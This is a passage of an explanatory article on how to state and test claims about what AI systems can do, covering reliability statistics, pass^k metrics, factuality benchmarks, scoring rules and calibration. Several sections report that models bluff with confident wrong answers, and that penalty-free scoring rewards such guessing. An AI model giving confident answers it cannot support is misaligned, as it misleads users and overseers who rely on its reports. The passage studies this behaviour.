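# Judging which tasks AI systems could do at a given date

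## What a claim about AI capability has to specify

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can do a given kind of task, to a given standard and with a given reliability, at a given date. Everyday versions, such as "AI can pass the bar exam" or "AI can't do research", leave out some of these parts, and some of the public disagreement about what AI can do comes from people filling them in differently. Employers act on such claims when they decide which work to hand over, and governments want to know whether a system could help someone write malware. Agreed methods for testing the claims are still new. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that ran until the end of March 2026, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

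### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model takes in a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that this core function does little by itself. Other software has to split the user's question into tokens, turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token. The pick usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

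Many current models write out some working before they answer, and a setting often called reasoning effort controls how much they write. More effort generally improves results and costs more, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a testers' guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

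An agent is a language model that works through many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and runs the loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

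Most evidence about capabilities comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools, settings or extra training to get a model's best performance.

### The six parts of a claim

A complete claim about AI capability specifies the system, the population of tasks, the standard of success, the reliability threshold, the amount of human help and the date.

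Naming the model is rarely enough to specify the system. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and treat everything else, including prompts, as background conditions of the test. They admit that this is largely a convention and that a very elaborate harness may amount to a new model. Anthropic counts the harness as part of the system. Either convention works if the claim specifies which one it uses. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with leaving this unclear. In its example, two clinics use an identical model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the question straight to the model. The other adds software that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before committing to an answer. The paper is about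 alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as people want, but its point also applies to ability, because a test of the bare model cannot distinguish between the two clinics' systems. The system also includes the budget, whether the tester counts it in steps, tokens or money, and the company that runs the model, since the same model can perform differently on different providers' machines.

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. The player has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve right now. A model that could search the web if somebody connected it to a browser is in much the same position.

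The population of tasks is the whole range of work the claim covers, and a test only samples it. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If all the test vases come from the Yuan dynasty, the person's score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The same problem affects benchmarks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source. Real security tasks, however, are not drawn from that source.

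A claim also has to define success in detail. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but under Anthropic's guide it succeeds only if the reservation is in the airline's database. Even a check like that can give the wrong verdict. In one benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the scoring rule marked it as a failure. Anthropic advises writing tasks so that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

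A claim about AI capability also has to specify how often the system must succeed. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not repeat it. Most people would deny that this player has the ability to hit the bull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Romy Jaster the view that a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. For an AI system, the reliability threshold is the success rate it must reach to count as able to do the task. This threshold has no natural value. Harding and Sharadin note that even a single success at producing hate speech may be a worry.

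People can easily leave human help out of a claim about AI capability, because they may hardly notice giving it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course, which the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, into an enjoyable website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game. After further feedback, the model produced a site that Mollick estimated would have taken people months. It made each repair in minutes but noticed none of the faults itself. Mollick's result is therefore good evidence for what Fable can do with a demanding editor, and weaker evidence for what it can do alone. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model is able to do X" from "a user is able to do X with the model", which can be true even when the first claim is false.

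A claim about AI capability needs a date because the systems change quickly. According to Anthropic, language models went from solving 40% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python software, to more than 80% in one year. The claim "Language models fail at most of these bugs" was therefore correct at the start of that year and wrong by the end. The relevant date is when the test was run, which can be months before the article reporting it was published.

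### Four meanings of "can"

Without further detail, "AI can do X" has at least four common meanings: AI has done X once, AI usually succeeds at X, AI does X reliably enough that nobody needs to check, or people routinely use AI for X. The meaning of "can" also varies outside AI. If a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, then on one influential account of "can", whether Jane "can ride her bike" depends on whether the speaker cares about her skills or about how she will get to work today.

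The easiest claim to establish is that a system has done a task once. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn his tiny keyboard, which has a few light-up keys, into a games console. Apparently no public instructions exist for this. The model studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps, worked out how to change the key colours and detect turns of the knob, and produced six games on the first try. That system can therefore do the task, but its success rate on similar requests is unknown. For some purposes the rate hardly matters, because someone who wants one working piece of malware can discard every failed attempt.

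When a person will review the work, the relevant meaning of "can do" is "usually does." An agent that is right 90% of the time can save a reviewer a great deal of time if the reviewer can spot the errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the US draft guide by researchers on agent reliability, notes that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system with a human in the loop but inadequate for one that runs by itself.

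Leaving a system unchecked therefore requires a higher success rate, and how much higher depends on how much harm the failures would do. For example, in Mollick's article, Fable 5.2 was told to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of attention a month. It screened 22 ideas and built a service that reads local governments' public agendas for sales leads. Mollick judged the plan worthy of a team of MBA students at the end of a semester, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business, because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. The experiment is evidence that Fable 5.2 can produce a plausible business plan, but not that it can run a business, and Mollick does not claim that it can.

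Ordinary use depends on prices, laws, habits and trust as well as on the system, and the evidence for it comes from sales figures and surveys. A reliable system may therefore have few users, and people may use an unreliable one every day, perhaps because its mistakes do little harm or go unnoticed.

### An invented example: booking a trip

A hypothetical travel company tests an agent in March on 100 requests, each for a return flight and two hotel nights within one country. The agent has a browser, a payment card and a limit of 50 steps, and the customer is available to answer its questions. A request counts as a success if the airline and the hotel both have the reservation on record, with the right names and dates and within the customer's price limit. The company wants at least 90 successes and gets 93, so on those terms the agent can book a trip. The table changes one part at a time,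 again with invented results.

| Part changed | New condition | Successes in 100 | Can it book a trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The same model in a plain chat window, with no browser or card | 0 | No |
| Tasks | Journeys through three countries, with visas and a wheelchair user | 58 | No |
| Standard | An experienced travel agent would also have been content with the choice | 74 | No |
| Reliability threshold | At least 99 successes | 93 | No |
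| Human help | The customer is offline and answers no questions | 70 | No |
| Date | The same agent in June, after the airline has redesigned its website | 61 | No |

Some changes to the test would raise the agent's score. If the company counted every session that ended with a confirmation message, the score might be 98, but five of those customers would have no seat or no room. If a clerk corrected each booking before payment, the agent might reach the stricter threshold of 99. Journalists could therefore cite this company's tests accurately to report either that AI can now book your holiday or that it still cannot.

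The same data lead to different conclusions depending on which of the four meanings is used. In March the agent had booked a trip at least once, and it usually succeeded. Whether anyone should leave it unchecked depends on the traveller. A firm that refunds bad bookings may accept seven failures in a hundred, but a person flying to a funeral probably will not. The 100 requests give no information about ordinary use.

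### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

One checked success shows that a task is possible for a system, but one failure shows only that this attempt failed. Barnett and Thiergart write that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

On Harding and Sharadin's reconstruction, AI researchers usually consider a model able to do something if it does it reliably under at least one set of conditions. A tester can therefore support a claim that a model has an ability by finding one such set, but refuting the claim would require ruling out every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type in one test, but the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt with a new harness.

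AI systems can also fail tasks because the test is faulty. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against reading a single failed item as a lack of capability, since the question may be ambiguous or the scoring software may misread the answer. In its guide, Anthropic recommends first suspecting that a task is broken when a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, fails it in every one of many attempts.

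A success establishes a capability only if somebody has ruled out coincidence, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer, 57, is correct but is no evidence that it can add. They propose varying the input. If the model is really adding, its answer will change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". Kevin would fail a similar test if he had only memorised which of the vases were forgeries.

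The asymmetry applies only to claims about what is possible. Once a claim fixes all six parts, a test can count against it. If the travel company's agent completes 61 of 100 bookings in June, that is strong evidence against the claim that this agent, with this harness, books at least 90 in 100 that month. If a better prompt raised the success rate in July, a different claim would be true. "AI cannot book a trip" is far harder to establish, because it covers harnesses that nobody has built yet.

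How much one success shows about capability also depends on how well people can check it. Factual questions, multi-step agent work and formal proof make good test cases because they differ in this respect. A grader can quickly compare a factual answer with a reference answer, but the check is reliable only if the reference is correct and up to date. Agent work produces results such as a reservation or a repaired program. Software can check some of these, but judging the quality of the rest may need an expert. Formal proofs can be checked almost completely. Lean, a formal language and proof checker, lets a computer verify every step, so a single accepted proof establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms, however many attempts came before it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

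## How often a system must succeed

A model's test results can vary widely by chance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. Anyone who saw only one of those runs would have misjudged the model. Testers therefore need to repeat a task before they call a system reliable, and to justify the success rate they require.

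### One success in k attempts, or k successes

Let p be the chance that a system succeeds on a single attempt at a task. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, two formulas describe what happens over k attempts:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is p^k.

The gap between the two numbers grows quickly with the number of attempts. At p = 0.9, at least one of eight attempts will almost surely succeed, since the chance that all eight fail is one in a hundred million. But the chance that all eight succeed is only 43%.

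Pass@k suits work such as formal proof, where someone can easily recognise a success and discard the failures. Failures in customer service can't always be discarded, because a failed attempt may already have cancelled the wrong flight. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for this kind of work.

The same multiplication applies to the steps within one job. If a job has twenty steps and any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly 82% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs correctly, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better.

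Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. Suppose they run a task n times and c of the runs succeed. Raising c/n to the power k would overstate pass^k on average, because lucky samples push the result up by more than unlucky ones pull it down. Yao and colleagues count combinations instead:

- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so n must be at least k. If nine of ten runs succeeded, 36 of the 45 pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%. The tester averages these estimates over all the tasks.

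### How much a sample can support

A system that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row. Thirty straight successes therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 10%. When no attempt fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 straight successes, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. If one attempt fails, showing 99% takes 473 attempts in total.

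When some attempts fail, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error. For pass-or-fail results it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of attempts and p is estimated by the observed success rate. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The hypothetical travel company's agent made 93 good bookings out of 100, which gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points and an interval from 88% to 98%. The agent met the company's target of 90 successes, but its true success rate could still be below 90%. To rule that out at 95% confidence, the agent would have needed 96 successes.

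Even that interval is a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula tends to understate uncertainty badly on small benchmarks, and they advise against using it for fewer than a few hundred items. For thirty successes out of thirty, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true success rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that avoid this problem, puts the travel agent's success rate between 86% and 97%.

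Repeating the same tasks removes only part of the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary pool. Some of the variance in the score comes from which questions were sampled, and the rest comes from chance in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

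Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores change from run to run. They took twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token) and ran each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes the chance. So a gain of two or three points that a developer reports from one run may be luck.

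### Questions that come in groups

The ordinary standard error assumes that each question adds fresh evidence. Many benchmarks violate this. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong together. For such cases Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

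Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions within the same group. If the scores in a group tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In real results from Anthropic's models, clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it hardly changed.

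If all groups have the same size m, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with a small Qwen model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of school maths problems, each made from a template. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates, which is related to Miller's method, raised this to 85%. That is still too low, because ten groups are too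 few to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu found a much weaker correlation within projects on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from twelve software projects.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so a tester who runs 100 tasks six times each does not have 600 independent results.

### What an average hides

An agent with an average success rate of 50% might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the rest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the independent evaluator METR, gives some evidence on this from a GPT-5 agent tested on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. These tasks are close to the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed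 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a system always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%. Its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^8, or about 33%. If every task had a 50% success rate, pass^8 would be only 0.4%. Retrying helps less than the average suggests, because pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is 67% for this mix of tasks but would be 99.6% if every task had a 50% success rate.

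These figures somewhat overstate the agent's reliability. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% success rate would get through all six attempts 53% of the time. The agent would therefore probably eventually fail at some of the tasks in the "always" third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects that time-horizon studies do not analyse variance between runs and so cannot distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one. METR's breakdown partly answers this objection for GPT-5, but a reader who sees only the headline number still can't tell how consistent the agent is.

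### Studies that repeat the same tasks

τ-bench originally had 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policy and change the right records. Software then compares the final database with the one correct outcome. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, succeeded at 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

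Li, Ko and colleagues' *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) is a much larger test of the same kind. It covers 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support, and the researchers ran each model twenty times on every task. An attempt fails if the agent leaves out a required change or makes an extra one. The table shows results from all three studies. Its last column gives what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

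| Agent | Study | k | One attempt | All k attempts | All k, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop tasks | Yao and colleagues | 8 | 61% | under 25% | 2% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 64% | 49% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 67% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 57% | 18% | under 0.1% |

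Every agent scored far above the figure in the last column, so each has some tasks at which it succeeds nearly every time. But no agent repeats all of its successes, and the single-attempt score is a poor guide to how many it will repeat. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single attempt and by 30 points when all twenty attempts must succeed. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts but only 11% every time.

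Two agents with the same single-attempt rate will fail the same number of customers if each customer is served once. The more consistent agent is still easier to use, because its owner can learn in testing which requests it gets wrong and give those to people. A clinic, for example, normally processes each case once, so the share of cases that go wrong depends on the single-attempt rate. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, instead treats pass^3, the share of cases an agent gets right in all three attempts, as the number that matters in practice, on the grounds that every individual case must succeed. Read alongside the single-attempt rate, pass^3 shows whether the agent fails on the same cases each time.

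Repeating identical tasks measures only one aspect of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, each time.
- Robustness: whether it copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
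- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows.

The Princeton University group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. They found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from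 wrong ones.

The paper's score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. The first version of the paper used a formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its published range of 30% to 75% is out of date. The corrected scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.55 to 0.87. One agent scores 0.80 with an accuracy of 17%, because failing a task every time also counts as consistent.

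How slowly reliability appears to improve depends on the benchmark and the scale. According to Princeton's result pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy on the airline tasks rose from 60% to 80% between the two models. Overall reliability, an average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose from 0.81 to 0.89. This rise was smaller, but it closed about two fifths of the gap to a perfect score, compared with about half for accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor, so the case that reliability lags behind accuracy is stronger on open-ended tasks. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and other harnesses might give different results.

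### Choosing a threshold

A reliability threshold should depend on how much a failure costs and how much it costs to catch one. Suppose a missed error costs L, and a person can reliably check each result for c. Checking is worthwhile when the failure rate times L is greater than c, so an agent can work unchecked only if its failure rate is below c/L. If a check costs $2 and a missed error costs $200, the reliability threshold is 99%. If a missed error costs $20,000, the threshold is 99.99%. Some tests of factual knowledge include a similar trade-off in their scoring by subtracting points for wrong answers.

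When someone will check the work, the success rate a system needs depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the job. If a job takes a person 30 minutes and checking the agent's attempt takes 3, trying the agent first saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in ten. The consequences of errors also help to explain which products have caught on. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, one participant finds AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because the research tools don't take costly actions in the real world.

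In *New Paper*, an article about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that autonomous work with high stakes would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that range. They say this judgement could prove wrong, and they do not derive the range from the costs of any particular job. Demonstrating 99.999% accuracy by testing alone would take about 300,000 consecutive successes. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could confirm, so regulators also set rules for how engineers design and check the software.

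Human error rates provide another standard. If trained clerks get 4% of bookings wrong, an employer who insists on 99.9% accuracy from an agent may reject one that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. The comparison is fair only if the clerks and the agent handle the same requests and their mistakes do similar damage. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally misnames a folder, and the other permanently deletes shared documents. Software can also repeat the same mistake more consistently than people do, so a flaw that a careful clerk would have caught may affect every customer with the same kind of request.

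METR's best-known measurements use a 50% success rate, a choice supported by statistical reasons rather than by any of these considerations. METR explains that measuring performance at 99% would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect agent scores 98%. At 50%, the same flaw matters much less. Tasks that an agent completes about half the time also show changes in ability most clearly, because almost every agent passes the easiest tasks and fails the hardest. METR reports that trends at 50% and 80% are very similar and expects the same at higher rates, but it has not measured those.

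A 50% success rate is enough for practical use only where checking is quick. In the example of the 30-minute job, an agent that succeeds half the time saves 12 minutes per job on average if each check takes 3 minutes, but nothing if each check takes 15 minutes. If nobody checks the work, half the jobs are wrong.

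## Testing whether a system gets facts right

The simplest factual test is a list of questions with known answers. A system can fail a question by declining to answer or by confidently giving a plausible but wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Hallucinations usually do more harm than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

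### Memory, search and supplied documents

A model can get a fact from its training, the web or a document the user supplies. Testers need to decide which source they are testing, because the causes of failure differ.

With search switched off, the test measures recall. Models rarely get facts wrong when they appear often in the training data, as Einstein's birthday does. Kalai and colleagues prove that rare, arbitrary facts lead to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate on average. Kalai and colleagues also point out that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a system with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

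When search is on, the test covers the model and its search tool together. The system can find facts from after its training, but it can also rely on an outdated page or misread a good one.

To test whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document, the grader checks whether the document supports it. A summary that repeats a mistake in the document is therefore faithful even though it is false. An answer can also be true when the source it cites does not support it. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) mentions a study, commissioned by the New York Times, of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers cited sources that did not support them.

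### Choosing questions with one stable answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA, from late 2024, has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, explains that the test is limited to short answers because a long answer can contain dozens of claims, and someone would have to check each one. The paper acknowledges that this leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones. The questions were hard for the models of the time, and GPT-4o got fewer than half of them right.

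Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, and too many of its questions were about certain topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a corrected set of 1,000 questions, with better instructions for the automatic grader. Like SimpleQA, it tests memory, so it doesn't measure how well a model searches.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines several tests. Its memory test uses questions that reflect the interests of many users. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the fact was probably in the model's training data. The answer must also stay the same over time, unless the question specifies a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" The researchers then kept only the questions that were difficult for models. Because the easy questions are missing, a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model gets 40% of users' questions wrong. Another part of FACTS tests faithfulness by giving the model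 a document and requiring an answer based on it.

In 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of search. Its question writers started with an obscure fact and wrote a question from clues to it, so the answer is hard to find but easy to check. Few people ask a search engine questions like these, and the writers can't be certain that only one answer fits the clues.

All of these tests avoid questions whose answers change. This keeps the answer key valid for years, but it excludes questions for which people most need current information, such as who is running for governor. Disputed answers cause a similar problem. If reputable sources give different lengths for a river, testers can accept a range or drop the question, but dropping such questions makes the test less representative of what people really ask.

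### Grading the answers

Graders usually sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Because a correct answer can take many forms, testers often have another language model compare each answer with the reference. That model also makes mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may accept a bluff. These mistakes affect some systems' scores more than others. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a system that gave 30 wrong answers gains three points on average, while a system that gave five gains half a point. Testers can estimate the effect on scores by having people regrade a random sample.

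### How the scoring rule decides the ranking

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. Bold gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10. Cautious gets 50 right and 5 wrong and declines 45. Which one is better depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 60% | 50% |
| Right answers as a share of attempts | 67% | 91% |
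| F-score (harmonic mean of the two shares above) | 63% | 65% |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | 45 |

Bold ranks first on accuracy, and Cautious ranks first under the other three rules. The share of attempted questions answered correctly is easy to exploit, because a system could answer one question it was sure of, decline the rest and score 100%. SimpleQA uses the F-score to balance that share against accuracy. The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing, because a system raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. For Bold, that threshold is about 32%.

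Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the penalty from the confidence that the tester wants. Let t be that confidence. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a system's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is greater than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the system's confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, which is the right-minus-wrong rule, and 9 points at 90%. At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. Accuracy is the case where t is zero, so wrong answers carry no penalty and even a wild guess is worth making.

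Bold and Cautious score the same when a wrong answer loses 0.4 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 29%. Cautious is the better choice for anyone who wants a system to be surer than that before it answers.

The researchers want testers to state the threshold in the instructions. A system that doesn't know the penalty has to guess how cautious to be, and its ranking partly depends on that guess. They also want the rule used in mainstream benchmarks, not just in special tests of hallucination. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that training models to do well on such tests teaches them to bluff. This scoring does reward bluffing, but a survey of scoring rules can't show how much of the bluffing it causes.

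*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of memory across many fields, subtracts points for wrong answers. At its launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their "hallucination rates" were 64% and 81% respectively. This rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, so Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives a score of roughly 0 for Grok 4 and −10 for GPT-5. Only three of the leading models scored above zero. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the example shows that models with the same accuracy can give wrong answers at quite different rates.

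On the same test, some models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, had lower accuracy but seldom bluffed. The paper suggests they may suit work with tools, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can send the question to a search engine.

### Calibration

A penalty for wrong answers helps only a system that can judge how likely it is to be right. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

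To measure calibration, testers need a confidence figure for each answer. They can ask the model for a percentage or, in a multiple-choice test, read the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. They then sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

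Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 50 answers and gets 40 right, and is 60% confident in another 50 and gets 30 right. Its confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and exact in the second, so the ECE is 5 points.

An error of that size can substantially lower a model's score. If the threshold is 85%, a wrong answer loses 5.67 points. The model answers the 50 questions on which it is 90% confident, gets 10 wrong and scores about −17. A calibrated model would have been 80% confident, declined them all and scored zero.

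Good calibration alone doesn't show a user which answers to check. The same model could state 70% confidence in all 100 answers. Since 70 are right, its ECE would be zero, but it would give the same confidence for right and wrong answers. The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA had a milder form of this problem.

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because systematic overconfidence or underconfidence would make the predictions worse. Later training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. So a calibration result for one version of a model may not hold for the version the public uses.

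### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Voting rules are a hard test of factual accuracy because they differ between states and counties and change between elections. A voter who gets a wrong deadline may be unable to vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test conducted before the US midterms. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned it from the firm Dewey Digital. By late October, the firm had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

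The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions, covering 63 close races as well as voting rules. This kept them from picking questions that the chatbots would get wrong. However, people may ask a chatbot longer questions than they type into a search box, and may ask follow-up questions.

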